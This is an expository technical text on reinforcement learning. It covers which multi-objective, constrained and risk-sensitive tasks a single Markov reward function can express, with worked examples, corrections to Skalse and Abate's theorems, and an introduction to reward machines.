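Huang and colleagues attribute part of the collapse in real training to sampling noise. They analyse a model that receives a reward of 1 for every answer. Every policy is then optimal and the average update is zero, but each update depends on which answers the model produces. They prove that these updates lower entropy on average if entropy is a concave function of the parameters along each update. The same holds if every answer receives −1.

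Sinha and colleagues trained agents on grids with several equally good regions. On a two-dimensional grid with four such regions, agents trained with GRPO, a common algorithm for training language models, mostly reached one of them, even with an entropy bonus. Dividing each outcome's reward by how often the agent currently reaches it cut the distance from the target distribution, which was proportional to reward, from 0.028 to 0.003. On a four-dimensional grid the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037. The divided reward depends on the agent's own policy, so it is not a Markov reward function. *MaD-RL* (2026) also uses rewards that depend on the model's current distribution of answers, with the aim of matching a chosen target.

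Kruszewski and colleagues tested a different remedy on mathematical proofs. They started with a 7-billion-parameter model and about 10,000 solvable problems in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs, and kept 200 of them for testing. Their method trains the model directly to match the reference policy with its wrong answers removed. A setting, α, changes how the method measures the distance to that target, penalising missing correct proofs more heavily at low values and wrong proofs more heavily at high values.

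Of all the methods tested, low values of α gave the highest share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts. High values gave the highest success rate on single attempts. The differences in problems solved were modest, since every model plotted solved between 80 and 90 per cent.

A common explanation for the usual loss of variety is the direction of the KL divergence in the standard penalty, which does little to discourage a model from ignoring some correct answers. GX-Chen and colleagues argued against this explanation in 2025. In their analysis, the direction does not have this effect if the model is flexible enough to reach the optimum exactly, and the rewards, the reference policy and the penalty's weight, β, matter more. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the case in which the model cannot reach the optimum. Suppose the best varied policy within reach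 is right 98 per cent of the time and has a KL divergence of 2 from the reference policy, while a narrow one is right 99 per cent of the time and has a divergence of 6. The narrow policy scores higher whenever its extra reward of 0.01 exceeds its extra penalty of 4β. At β = 0.001, training therefore favours the narrow policy, even though the optimum for a fully flexible model is varied.

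## Which ways of combining several objectives pass the test?

An agent with several objectives receives a reward for each one at every step, so each policy has several values. Different policies may be best on different objectives, so the designer needs a rule for choosing among them. Two common rules always pass the mixing test: maximising a weighted sum of the values, and giving one objective strict priority while using the next only to break ties. Rules that protect the worst-performing objective, or keep an objective above a floor, often fail.

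### Six rules in one example

Suppose an agent has one state and two actions. Action A yields 1 on the first objective and 0 on the second, written (1, 0), and action B yields (0, 1). A policy takes A with probability p. Multiplying all values by 1 − γ turns them into averages per step, so the policy's values are J₁ = p and J₂ = 1 − p. With only one state, a coin-toss mixture gives the same values as a fresh toss at every step, so we need not distinguish them yet.

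A weighted sum w₁J₁ + w₂J₂ is highest at p = 1 if w₁ is larger and at p = 0 if w₂ is larger. If the weights are equal, every p is optimal. A weighted sum passes the test in every environment, because adding the weighted rewards at each step gives a single Markov reward function.

If the first objective has strict priority, only p = 1 is optimal. The second objective has no effect because no two policies tie on the first.

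Maximising the worst objective means maximising the smaller of p and 1 − p, which is highest at p = ½. The only optimal policy is random, as in rock, paper, scissors, so decomposition fails.

A designer could also set a threshold of 0.8 for each objective and ask the agent to meet as many as possible. Policies with p of at least 0.8 meet the first threshold, and those with p of at most 0.2 meet the second. No policy meets both, so all of these are optimal. A fair coin toss between "always A" and "always B" gives 0.5 on each objective and meets neither threshold, so it is not optimal.

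If the agent must instead maximise the second objective while keeping the first at 0.3 or more, the only optimal policy is p = 0.3. If policies are scored by their best single objective, only p = 0 and p = 1 are optimal.

| Rule | Optimal p | Closure | Decomposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, equal weights | every p | holds | holds |
| Strict priority for objective 1 | 1 | holds | holds |
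| Best worst objective | ½ | holds | fails |
| Most thresholds of 0.8 met | at most 0.2 or at least 0.8 | fails | fails |
| Best objective 2, with objective 1 at least 0.3 | 0.3 | holds | fails |
| Best single objective | 0 or 1 | fails | holds |

Whether each rule is concave or convex in the occupancy measure explains the pattern. The smaller of two values is concave, so its optimal policies are closed under coin tosses, as with the exploration objectives. The larger of two values is convex, so a mixture cannot beat both of its components, and the components of an optimal mixture must also be optimal. A weighted sum is both concave and convex, so it has both properties. A floor leaves a convex set of permitted policies, which preserves closure under coin tosses, but it can cut through a face of the polytope and create a new corner there, such as p = 0.3. Counting thresholds is neither concave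 nor convex, so neither property is guaranteed.

The rule based on the worst objective can fail closure under recombination, as did the concave objective for which the van's two loops were optimal. Suppose the van's first objective rewards road 1 and its second rewards road 2, scaled so that the depot and the shop count equally. Policies 12 and 21 are then optimal under the rule, since both score (1, 1), but their recombinations 11 and 22 are not, since they score (2, 0) and (0, 2).

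Maximising the worst objective doesn't require memory under Skalse and Abate's definition, which compares expected values. A memoryless policy can match the occupancy measure of any policy with memory, so the agent needs only randomness. Skalse and Abate suggest that memory may be needed because the best action may depend on how much of each reward the agent has already collected. That would matter if the rule compared the totals within each run. Under the expected-value rule, an agent that tosses one coin and then always takes A or always takes B is optimal, with expected values of (½, ½), even though each run yields no reward for one of the objectives.

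### Adding a compromise

If we add an action C that yields (0.8, 0.8), "always C" becomes the only optimal policy both for the worst objective and for the thresholds, so both optimal sets now pass the test. Under strict priority, "always A" is still the only optimal policy. Under the best single objective, "always A" and "always B" are still optimal but their mixtures are not. With the floor of 0.3, the agent takes C with probability 0.375 and B otherwise, which gives (0.3, 0.925). Whether a rule passes can therefore depend on which actions are available.

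Designers who don't want to commit to a rule sometimes accept any undominated policy. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. "Always A" and "always B" are both undominated, because no other policy reaches 1 on either objective. But C dominates their fair mixture, which gives (0.5, 0.5), so the set of undominated policies is not closed under mixing. The set was closed before we added C, because every policy was undominated.

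Decomposition does hold for this set. Every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum with positive weights, and any policy that uses only the same actions also maximises that sum. With weights of 4 and 1, A and C tie at 4 and B gets 1, so the optimal policies are all the mixtures of A and C. Weights of 1 and 4 give the mixtures of B and C. These two families make up the whole undominated set, but no single reward function can make only these policies optimal. If A and B are both optimal, so are their mixtures, which are outside the set.

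The designer may also have little control within a family. Suppose the ideal balance is (0.9, 0.4), halfway between A and C. Weights of 4 and 1 make a policy with that balance optimal, but they make "always A" and "always C" optimal too. Under any other ratio of weights, the policy is worse than at least one of the three actions.

### Why a penalty cannot replace a floor

Constraints are a common alternative to designing a single reward. A constrained problem maximises one value while keeping others above set minimums. In *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained RL*, Roy, Girgis and colleagues contrast the reward hypothesis with examples of trained agents behaving in unforeseen ways, and use constraints to specify behaviour more directly.

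A designer might hope to turn the floor into a bonus with a suitable weight λ. In the example with two actions, the objective would become

J₂ + λ(J₁ − 0.3) = (1 − p) + λ(p − 0.3).

If λ is below 1, the best policy is p = 0, which violates the floor. If λ is above 1, the best policy is p = 1, which gives up the second objective entirely. At the correct weight, λ = 1, every policy scores 0.7, so p = 0.3 is optimal but so is every other policy.

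Csaba Szepesvári calls this the "scalarization fallacy" in his blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020). Whenever a constrained problem requires randomness, some optimal policies for the combined reward are deterministic and so do not solve the original problem. He concludes that the reward hypothesis appears limiting for problems with such constraints.

The weight can still help if it keeps changing during learning. In a simulation with one state and two actions, Szepesvári minimised the probability x of the first action subject to x ≥ ½. When the weight adjusted faster than the policy, x settled at ½, though slowly and with oscillations. When the policy adjusted faster, x kept swinging between its extremes, because a deterministic policy is optimal for almost every fixed weight. As with Zahavy and colleagues' changing rewards, the agent can use an ordinary reward at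 each moment even though no fixed reward expresses the task.

A constraint on expected value can also make the best choice in one state depend on how often the agent starts in another, which doesn't happen with an ordinary reward. In another of Szepesvári's examples, an agent in the left state can stay, for a reward of 0, or move right, for 1 on the main objective and −1 on the constrained one. In the right state it can only stay, which yields 1 on both. Only the first step counts, and the expected constrained value must be at least 0. An agent that always starts on the left must therefore stay there. But if a quarter of runs start on the right, their surplus on the constrained objective allows the agent to move right in one third of the runs that start on the left. No single policy is therefore best for every starting distribution.

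With n floors, some optimal memoryless policy randomises in at most n states. Customers or regulators might object to any randomness, but ruling it out makes the problem much harder. Szepesvári proves that checking whether some deterministic policy satisfies the constraints is NP-hard. His proof uses a map of N towns and a reward of 1 each time the agent leaves its starting town. A floor and a ceiling on the value can force the agent to return after exactly N steps. A deterministic policy can do this only by visiting every other town once, and deciding whether such a tour exists is a well-known NP-hard problem.

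A floor can also apply to the probability of staying safe. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023), in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, minimise expected cost over a fixed number of steps while keeping the whole run safe with at least a given probability. They show that a coin-toss mixture of two deterministic policies is optimal if each policy can depend on whether the run has already become unsafe. If one is safe with probability 0.99, the other with probability 0.9, and the floor is 0.95, the agent chooses the safer one with probability 5/9. The less safe policy violates the floor on its own, and the safer one has a higher expected cost than the mixture, so the components of an optimal mixture need not be optimal. Schmid and colleagues warn that such policies can be "controversial", because when every safe action has a high cost, the best policy may choose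 actions that are likely to be unsafe.

### Which orderings can one reward reproduce?

A rule for combining objectives usually ranks all policies, not only the best ones. Skalse and Abate prove that if a Markov reward function reproduces the whole ranking, some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards does too. A reward function with the same states, actions, transitions and discount factor therefore cannot express any other kind of trade-off.

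The proof has four steps.

1. Suppose a reward function R reproduces the ranking. The value under R and the value on each objective are all dot products with the occupancy measure.
2. Policies with the same value on every objective rank equally, so R must also give them the same value.
3. This remains true outside the set of occupancy measures, anywhere in the smallest flat space that contains it. Take two points x₁ and x₂ in that space which agree on every objective, and shrink them towards an occupancy measure x, giving x + α(x₁ − x) and x + α(x₂ − x). If α is small enough, both new points are occupancy measures. They still agree on every objective, so R gives them the same value by step 2. Since R is linear, it gives x₁ and x₂ the same value too.
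4. R is therefore a linear function that can change only when one of the objectives changes. Any such function is a weighted sum of the objectives, plus perhaps a constant, which does not affect the ranking.

Step 2 is an extra assumption. Skalse and Abate define a rule as anything that takes the objectives' value functions and returns a ranking of policies. A rule that ignores the objectives and ranks policies by some unrelated reward fits this definition, but the theorem does not hold for it.

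Step 3 needs a correction. The proof works if x is the occupancy measure of a policy that takes every action with positive probability, such as one that chooses uniformly at random. The published version lets x be any occupancy measure because it treats the set of occupancy measures as open, meaning that one can move a little way from any point in any direction without leaving the set. The set is in fact a polytope that includes its sides and corners, so it is closed. From "always A", for example, one cannot increase the probability of A. The proof relies on a lemma from an earlier paper by Skalse and Abate, *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which covers only policies that take every action with positive probability. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses the matching fact that at the edge of the set, some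 action in some state has an occupancy of 0.

The theorem allows negative weights. Suppose C yields only (0.4, 0.4), and the designer wants "always C" because it is the most balanced of the three deterministic policies. No weighted sum with positive weights selects it, because A or B always scores higher. Weights of −1 and −1 do select it, because C then scores −0.8 while A and B each score −1. But this reward penalizes both objectives, so "always C" also scores higher than the fair mixture of A and B, which is better on both.

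### The link to Harsanyi's theorem

Skalse and Abate compare their result to economist John Harsanyi's 1955 theorem about combining the preferences of a group. Harsanyi assumed that each person's preferences, and the group's, follow expected utility, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever every person's expected utility is the same in both. The group's utility must then be a linear combination of the individual utilities. In the reinforcement learning version, the objectives replace the people, and the single reward function replaces the group's utility. The indifference condition is the assumption in step 2.

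The new theorem does not follow directly from Harsanyi's. As Skalse and Abate state it, Harsanyi's theorem assumes finitely many outcomes and a condition that covers every lottery over them. But an environment may have infinitely many possible runs, and its policies can produce only some of the distributions over runs. Skalse and Abate point out that Harsanyi's conclusion can fail under these weaker conditions. It holds here because a run affects values only through a finite list of discounted state and action counts.

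### The exceptions

The theorem gives a simple way to show that no Markov reward function can express a rule's ranking. If policies tie under a Markov reward function, their coin-toss mixture ties with them. When a rule scores each policy by its worst objective, "always A" and "always B" tie at 0 but their fair mixture scores ½, so no Markov reward function reproduces the ranking. Adding C does not change this, although it made the rule's optimal set expressible. Replacing the minimum with a smooth approximation, which Skalse and Abate also define, does not change it either, because the fair mixture still scores higher than "always A" and "always B".

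Their corollaries list the cases in which four of the rules can be reproduced after all.

| Rule | Stated exceptions |
|---|---|
| Strict priority | All objectives that distinguish between policies rank them in the same or exactly opposite order |
| Best worst objective | One objective is never higher than any other, whatever the policy |
| Most thresholds met | No threshold separates some policies from others |
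| Floor on objective 1 | Both objectives rank policies in the same order, or every policy meets the floor, or no policy exceeds it |

Only one objective matters in the first two cases, and all policies tie in the third. In all other cases, the number of thresholds met jumps between whole numbers, while the value under a Markov reward function changes gradually from one policy to another.

Two of the entries need changes. The exception for maximizing the worst objective should also cover objectives that rank policies in the same order. If one action yields (2, 3) and the other (0, −1), a policy that takes the first action with probability x has values 2x and 4x − 1 on the two objectives. The second value is lower only when x is below ½, but the smaller of the two always rises with x, so the first objective's reward alone reproduces the ranking.

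The exception for the floor is too generous when the highest possible value of the first objective equals the floor exactly. Policies that reach this value meet the floor, and the second objective then ranks them. This is a case of strict priority at the top of the ranking, and a Markov reward function may be unable to reproduce it. The exception is safe if no policy reaches the floor. (The formula in the proof also treats policies exactly at the floor as if they had missed it. In the example with two actions, this would rank the best policy, p = 0.3, level with the worst of those that meet the floor. Applying the formula's first case only below the floor corrects this.)

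### Strict priority: the right optimum but the wrong ranking

Strict priority is the clearest example of how expressing an optimal set differs from expressing an ordering. Its optimal set can always be described by listing the allowed actions in each state. To make these lists, we keep only the best actions for the first objective, and then keep only the best remaining actions for the second. A reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others then has exactly the right optimal policies. A weighted sum with a small enough weight on the second objective also works.

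Actions A, B and C have values (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.8, 0.8), so the sum J₁ + 0.01J₂ gives them 1, 0.01 and 0.808. "Always A" is therefore the only optimal policy, as it should be. To test the rest of the ranking, we can compare "always C" with a policy that takes A with probability 0.8 + δ and B otherwise, which has values (0.8 + δ, 0.2 − δ).

| δ | Better under strict priority | Weighted sum for the A–B mixture | Better under the weighted sum |
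|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | always C | 0.802 | always C |
| 0.001 | the mixture | 0.803 | always C |
| 0.01 | the mixture | 0.812 | the mixture |

The weighted sum is wrong whenever δ is above 0 but below about 0.006. A smaller weight narrows this range but doesn't eliminate it, and a weight of 0 makes the two policies tie at δ = 0, where strict priority prefers C. No other Markov reward function matches strict priority at every δ ≥ 0 either. Value changes continuously with δ, so if the mixture had a higher value than C for every positive δ, its value at δ = 0 would be at least as high as C's.

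We can see the same thing by plotting J₁ horizontally and J₂ vertically. The policies fill a triangle with corners A, B and C. Under a reward function, policies with the same return lie on a straight line, and the lines for different returns are parallel. Strict priority prefers the point further to the right, or the higher point if both are on the same vertical line. Vertical reward lines would tie points that strict priority ranks by height, and tilted lines would tie some points with lower points further to the right, so neither reproduces the full ranking. But the optimal policies are only those on the highest-return line that touches the triangle, and that line touches it only at A as long as J₂'s weight is positive and less than a quarter of J₁'s.

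Skalse and Abate prove the general case with a theorem from *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022). Under this theorem, two reward functions rank all policies identically if each distinguishes between some policies and they never strictly disagree about which of two policies is better. A reward function that reproduced strict priority could never strictly disagree with the first objective, so it would rank policies exactly as that objective does and could not break its ties.

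The problem comes from comparing stochastic policies. A finite environment has finitely many deterministic policies, so there is a smallest gap between different values of the first objective. If the weight on the second objective is too small for that objective to outweigh this gap, the weighted sum reproduces the whole ranking of deterministic policies. The gap may be tiny in a large environment.

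When stochastic policies are included, no function of the two values, continuous or not, can reproduce the ranking. In the triangle, each value of J₁ between 0 and 1 has a vertical segment of policies. To reproduce the ranking with a single score, each segment would need its own range of numbers, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would then contain a different fraction, which is impossible because there are uncountably many segments but only countably many fractions.

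Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, explain strict priority through the standard axioms of expected utility. Strict priority violates one of these axioms, continuity, which requires that for any three strictly ranked options, some lottery between the best and worst is exactly as good as the middle one. For example, "always A" is better than "always C", which is better than taking A with probability 0.8 and B otherwise. No lottery between the best and worst of these is exactly as good as "always C", because the lottery is better if it gives the best option any chance at all, and worse if it does not.

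Another axiom, independence, requires that mixing two options with the same third option, in the same proportions, leaves their ranking unchanged. Strict priority satisfies this axiom, but the rules based on the worst objective, thresholds, floors and the best single objective can all violate it. Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy the other axioms but not continuity can always be represented by a list of utilities in strict priority. Shakerinava and colleagues extend this result to sequences of events. If they also assume temporal γ-indifference, the axiom of Bowling and colleagues, each utility in the list is a discounted sum of rewards.

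Their main application is an outcome so bad that any chance of it outweighs every other consideration. In one of their examples, an agent gives up a high reward because the route to it is more dangerous. From another state, where two routes are equally safe, it takes the one with the higher reward. They find that optimal policies under strict priority keep many of the convenient properties of optimal policies for a single reward, while optimal policies for constrained problems do not.

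## Do tasks that limit risk or aim for a target total pass the test?

Most of these tasks fail the test under recombination, and some also fail it under coin-toss mixing. An ordinary reward function compares policies only by their average total reward. In an example from Skalse and Abate, a designer prefers a guaranteed total of 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0, but an agent that maximises its expected reward takes the gamble because it averages 5.5.

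One way to express such caution is to apply a utility function to each run's total and maximise the average utility. Another is to score the whole distribution of totals, for example by its mean minus its variance. Unlike the average utility, such a score need not be linear in the probabilities of the runs.

### Utilities of the total

Suppose an agent makes two choices, each in a different state, and each choice adds 0 or 1 to an undiscounted total. One designer needs a total of at least 1 and has no use for more, so the utility is the smaller of the total and 1. Another designer wants a total of exactly 1, so the utility is 1 for that total and 0 for any other.

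| Behaviour | Smaller of total and 1 | Exactly 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 then 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 then 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 then 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 then 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Fresh fair coin at each step | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| One fair toss between "0 then 1" and "1 then 0" | 1 | 1 |

"0 then 1" and "1 then 0" are optimal for both designers, but combining the first step of "0 then 1" with the second step of "1 then 0" gives "0 then 0", which has utility 0. With the first utility, every deterministic policy except "0 then 0" is optimal, as in the van's "anything except 22" task. With the second, only the two policies that add 1 exactly once are optimal, as in the loop task. No Markov reward function makes exactly these policies optimal in either case.

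These tasks do pass the test for coin-toss mixtures, because the expected utility of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' expected utilities. A coin-toss mixture of optimal policies is therefore also optimal, whatever the utility function or environment. The behaviours in the last two rows of the table have the same occupancy measure, as the van's two fair mixtures do, so every Markov reward function gives them the same value.

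Decomposition holds here because the agent visits each state only once. Randomising in each state is then equivalent to drawing a deterministic policy at the start. The expected utility is an average over the policies that might be drawn, so it reaches the maximum only if each of them does. Decomposition can fail if both choices happen in the same state. If an agent without memory adds 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise at each choice, its total is exactly 1 with probability 2p(1 − p). This is highest at p = ½, while "always 0" and "always 1" never give a total of 1.

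Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, use the examples of collecting exactly three apples and finishing a game of Pong with a score of two. They remark that a conventional reward for the apples would have to depend on how many had already been collected, giving 1 for the third apple and 0 otherwise. Unless the run ends at the third apple, even that reward does not discourage collecting a fourth. Their own objective is to minimise the expected distance from the target, which penalises four apples as much as two.

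### When past earnings change the best action

In the two-choice example, the agent can plan its total in advance. Suppose instead that the first step adds 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the agent controls only the second. It must add 1 after a 0 and 0 after a 1 to finish with exactly 1. If its state does not show the reward earned so far, it hits the target half the time whatever it does.

Risk-averse utilities can have the same effect. The next table compares a guaranteed reward of 1 with an even chance of 0 or 3, for an agent that has earned nothing and for one that has earned 1.

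| Utility | Earned so far | Sure 1 | Gamble | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| √total | 0 | 1 | 0.87 | sure 1 |
| √total | 1 | 1.41 | 1.5 | gamble |
| −2^(−total) | 0 | −0.5 | −0.563 | sure 1 |
| −2^(−total) | 1 | −0.25 | −0.281 | sure 1 |

With the square-root utility, the agent should gamble only if it has already earned something. With the exponential utility, having earned 1 halves both expected utilities, so their order stays the same. In general, past earnings of c multiply every expected utility by 2^(−c), so they never affect the choice.

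Exponential utility therefore passes the mixing test if there is no discounting, the number of steps is fixed and the state includes the step number. The best actions then depend only on the state, so each state has its own list of them. An agent can find these actions by working backwards from the last step and choosing the best action in each state. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* (Marthe, Garivier and Vernade, 2023) shows that, among continuous ways of scoring the distribution of totals, this method works in every environment only for the expected total, exponential utilities and scores that rank distributions in the same way as one of these.

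Their proof relies on two necessary properties. Mixing two distributions with the same third distribution must not reverse their order, and adding the same amount to every total must not reverse it either. Every expected utility has the first property, but a square-root utility lacks the second. *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients* (2026) lists the entropic risk measure among the commonly used measures of risk. This measure has both properties because it is a rescaled exponential utility.

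The exception no longer holds with discounting. Suppose an agent faces the choice in the table at every step, with γ = 0.9 and the utility −2^(−total). Rewards at step t are multiplied by 0.9^t, and caution matters less as the stakes shrink. The sure reward is better while this factor is above about 0.69, so the agent should take it on steps 0 to 3 and gamble from step 4 onwards. A policy based on the state alone can't make this switch, because the state never changes. *Reinforcement Learning for Exponential Utility* (2026) also notes that the optimal policy under discounting need not be the same at every step.

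### Penalising variance

A task that scores a policy by the mean of its total minus the variance of that total fails closure, even under coin-toss mixing. Suppose the agent chooses once between a sure 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3. The sure option has mean 1 and variance 0, so it scores 1. The gamble has mean 2 and variance 1, so it also scores 1, and both options are optimal. Choosing between them with a fair coin gives a mean of 1.5, and the average of the squared total is 3. The variance is therefore 3 − 1.5² = 0.75 and the score is 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, so the mixture is not optimal.

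The mixture scores lower because it adds uncertainty about which option the agent will get. If the agent gambles with probability p, the variance is the weighted average of the two variances plus p(1 − p) times the squared difference between the means. This extra term is zero when the means are equal, so the agent can mix two optimal options with equal means without loss. The term also makes the score convex, so the components of an optimal mixture must also be optimal, as with the best single objective.

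Oddly, the gamble and the sure option get the same score, even though the gamble never gives less and gives 2 more half the time. With any heavier penalty on variance, the agent would reject the gamble.

*Mean-Variance Optimization in Markov Decision Processes* (Mannor and Tsitsiklis, 2011) describes a related problem in longer tasks, where an agent that receives unexpectedly large early rewards may seek losses to keep the variance of its total small. In one example, the agent can stop immediately with 0, or take a step that gives a reward of 0 or 1 with equal probability and then choose whether to add another 1. If no variance is allowed, an agent that sees only its state must stop immediately. An agent that also knows its total so far can continue and always finish with 1, but it must refuse the second reward if the first was 1.

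A limit on variance can also make randomness necessary. In another of their examples, action a has mean 0 and variance 0, action b has mean 1 and variance 1, and the variance must not exceed ½. Taking b with probability p gives a variance of 2p − p², so the best policy takes b about 29 per cent of the time. Neither action is optimal on its own, because always taking b breaks the limit and always taking a gives a mean of 0. Decomposition therefore fails, as it did with a floor on one objective.

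Such tasks can be hard to solve as well as to express. Mannor and Tsitsiklis prove that deciding whether any policy has zero variance is NP-hard. In their construction, half the runs end immediately with a total of 0. In the rest, the agent passes through a series of states, and at each one it must either add that state's whole number to its total or subtract it. The variance is 0 only if the additions and subtractions cancel, so the agent has to divide the numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is a well-known NP-hard problem.

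### Averaging the worst outcomes

Conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall when it measures losses, is the average total over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 10 per cent. This example uses the worst half to keep the arithmetic simple. A sure 1 scores 1. A gamble that pays 0 with probability 1/4 and 2 otherwise also scores 1, because its worst half is equal parts 0 and 2. An even coin toss between the two options pays 0 with probability 1/8, 1 with probability 1/2 and 2 with probability 3/8. Its worst half contains all the 0s and three quarters of the 1s, so it scores 0.75, less than either option alone, and closure fails again.

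Tselishchev (2019) proves in *On the Concavity of Expected Shortfall* that a mixture's expected shortfall is never lower than the weighted average of its components' shortfalls, so its CVaR is never higher than the weighted average of theirs. When CVaR is the average of the worst half of outcomes, this holds because the components' worst halves together make up half of the mixture's outcomes, and no half of those outcomes has a lower average than the worst half. The mixture's CVaR equals the weighted average if both components have the same cut-off between their worst half and the rest. For example, a sure 1 and an even chance of 1 or 3 both have a worst half of only 1s, and so does any mixture of them.

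CVaR is nevertheless closely related to the first utility in this section. Ávila Pires and colleagues use a result by Nicole Bäuerle and Jonathan Ott, which for the worst fraction τ amounts to

CVaR = the largest value, over all thresholds b, of b − (average shortfall below b)/τ.

For a fixed b, maximising this expression means maximising the average of the smaller of the total and b. That average is an expected utility, so the fixed-b task is closed under coin-toss mixing. Closure fails for the full task because different optimal policies may need different values of b. In the example, the best b is 1 for the sure option and 2 for the gamble, and neither value gives the coin toss a score of 1.

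Each fixed threshold gives a utility of the total, so the best action can again depend on past earnings. Researchers have tried to replace the agent's history with a running risk level that the agent updates at each step. *On the Fundamental Limitations of Dual Static CVaR Decompositions* (2025) explains why this method fails, despite published proofs that it finds the best policy, and shows that it can overestimate a policy's CVaR.

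In finance, this kind of closure is called "convex level sets", which means that a mixture of two equally risky positions is exactly as risky as either one (Delbaen, Bellini and colleagues, 2014, *Risk Measures with the CxLS property*). *Scoring Interval Forecasts* (2020) lists expected shortfall and variance as the most relevant measures without this property.

Some measures of risk are closed under coin-toss mixing without being expected utilities. An expectile, for example, is the number at which the average excess above it equals the average shortfall below it, after shortfalls are given extra weight. If shortfalls count three times, a sure 1 and an even chance of 0 or 4 both have an expectile of 1, and so does every mixture of them. Expectiles can still fail under recombination, because the policies with the highest expectile m also maximise an expected utility, where the utility is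 the excess above m minus three times the shortfall below it.

A designer can also aim for a whole distribution of totals, such as 0 and 1 equally often. Ávila Pires and colleagues measure how far a policy's distribution is from such a target. "Always 0" and "always 1" are equally far from this one, but a fair coin toss between them matches it exactly, so decomposition fails, as it did for rock, paper, scissors.

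### Can a second reward function make the agent cautious?

Under any increasing utility, a run with a larger total ranks higher, so caution changes only the ranking of gambles over runs. A designer might therefore look for a second reward function that ranks all runs in the same order as the original but makes large totals less attractive relative to small ones.

Skalse and Abate prove that no such function exists if γ is at least ½ and every sequence of states and actions counts as a possible run. If two Markov reward functions rank all these runs identically, their returns satisfy G₁ = b · G₂ + a for some constants a and b, with b > 0, so the two functions also rank all gambles identically.

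The main step of the proof concerns runs that use only two state-action pairs, h and l. Suppose h has the highest reward under the first function and l the lowest. The discounted weight of the steps on which a run uses h is

a₀ + a₁γ + a₂γ² + …,

where each digit aₜ is 1 if the run uses h at step t and 0 otherwise. This is an expansion in base 1/γ. For γ = ½ it is ordinary binary, in which every number from 0 to 2 has an expansion. For larger γ the base is below 2, so the digits 0 and 1 are still enough. A run can therefore give h any share of the total weight. With γ = ½, using h on every even-numbered step gives it a share of 2/3.

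Skalse and Abate finish with a geometric argument, but the following one is shorter. For any other pair t, some run of h and l has exactly the same return under the first reward function as repeating t forever. The two runs must then also have equal returns under the second. The reward of t therefore lies the same fraction of the way from the reward of l to that of h under both functions. Since this holds for every t, one function is a scaled and shifted copy of the other.

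So no Markov reward function has a return equal to a standard risk-averse utility of another reward function's return. Skalse and Abate list the exponential, power, logarithmic and quadratic utilities.

They leave open whether the theorem needs γ to be at least ½, but it does need some lower limit. Suppose γ = 0.1, and one reward function gives three pairs the rewards 0, 0.4 and 1, while another gives them 0, 0.5 and 1. Under both functions, the first step on which two runs differ decides which run is better, because it makes a difference of at least 0.4 times that step's weight, and all later steps together can offset at most about 0.11 times that weight. The two functions therefore rank all runs identically, but neither is a scaled and shifted copy of the other.

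The result about standard utilities can be shown without the limit. Consider four runs that differ only in whether each of the first two steps has a high or a low reward. Under any Markov reward function, the returns of "high, high" and "low, low" have the same sum as those of "high, low" and "low, high". This is the identity that ruled out the loop task. A strictly concave utility breaks this equality because the first two returns are further apart than the other two. With γ = ½, rewards of 1 and 0 and nothing afterwards, the square roots of the returns add up to 1.22 for the first pair and 1.71 for the second.

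Without discounting, a Markov reward function can thus express the set of policies that are optimal under exponential utility, but not the ranking that exponential utility gives to all policies. The same is true of strict priority among objectives.

The theorem has an exception for some environments in which many sequences of states and actions are impossible. In a tree-shaped environment, where only one route leads to each state and no rewards follow the end of a branch, the designer can set the return of every run separately. The two-choice example would have this shape if the agent were in one state after adding 0 and in another after adding 1. The designer could then give no reward for the first choice and a reward equal to the utility of the total for the second. For a target of exactly 1, the lists allow either choice at the start, only 1 after a 0, and only 0 after a 1.

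Skalse and Abate give this exception little weight, because the designer would need detailed knowledge of the environment and the reward would not produce the same behaviour in another one. But the exception exists because each state in a tree determines the agent's total so far, and a designer can supply the same information in other environments by adding the running total to the state.

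## What must be added to a reward function to express the tasks that fail?

The remedy depends on why the task fails. If the right action depends on past events, the designer can add memory to the state, though sometimes adding the total reward so far is enough. If the task sets limits on expected values, several reward functions with thresholds can express it. If the task concerns what the agent could do as well as what it does, the reward has to depend on the environment's transition probabilities. Each addition has drawbacks, and none makes every task expressible.

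### Memory

"Always move in the same direction" fails because the robot's coordinates do not show which way it was going. To fix this, the state must also record the first direction the robot took. All four directions are allowed on the first move, and only the recorded direction is allowed afterwards. A reward of 0 for allowed moves and −1 for all others then expresses the instruction.

Closure holds once the state records the robot's first move as well as its coordinates. The harmful recombinations copied "always left" in one cell and "always up" in the next. With the record, the same cell is one state for a robot that set off left and another for a robot that set off up. "Always up" never reaches the first of these states, so a recombination can't copy its action there. A robot can also toss a coin for its first move and then follow the record. No policy over the coordinates alone could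 carry out this coin-toss mixture, but over the enlarged state it is an ordinary stochastic policy.

If the robot may start in any cell, the enlarged task accepts more than the original four policies. For example, the robot may go left when it starts in one cell and up when it starts in another. On an open three-by-three grid, there are 4⁹ = 262,144 acceptable ways to assign a first move to each starting cell. Every run still keeps to one direction, which is probably all the designer wanted, so no record of a single run could rule out the additional policies.

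Rodrigo Toro Icarte and colleagues introduced *reward machines* in 2018 to write down such a memory. In the definition that Subramani and colleagues use, a reward machine has a finite set of internal states, including a starting state. Each step in the environment moves the machine from one internal state to another, and that move determines which reward function applies to the step. A machine with a single internal state is an ordinary Markov reward function.

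For the van's loop task, three internal states are enough. They record which road the van took last, if any.

| Internal state | Van takes road 1 | Van takes road 2 |
|---|---|---|
| No trip yet | reward 0, go to "last road 1" | reward 0, go to "last road 2" |
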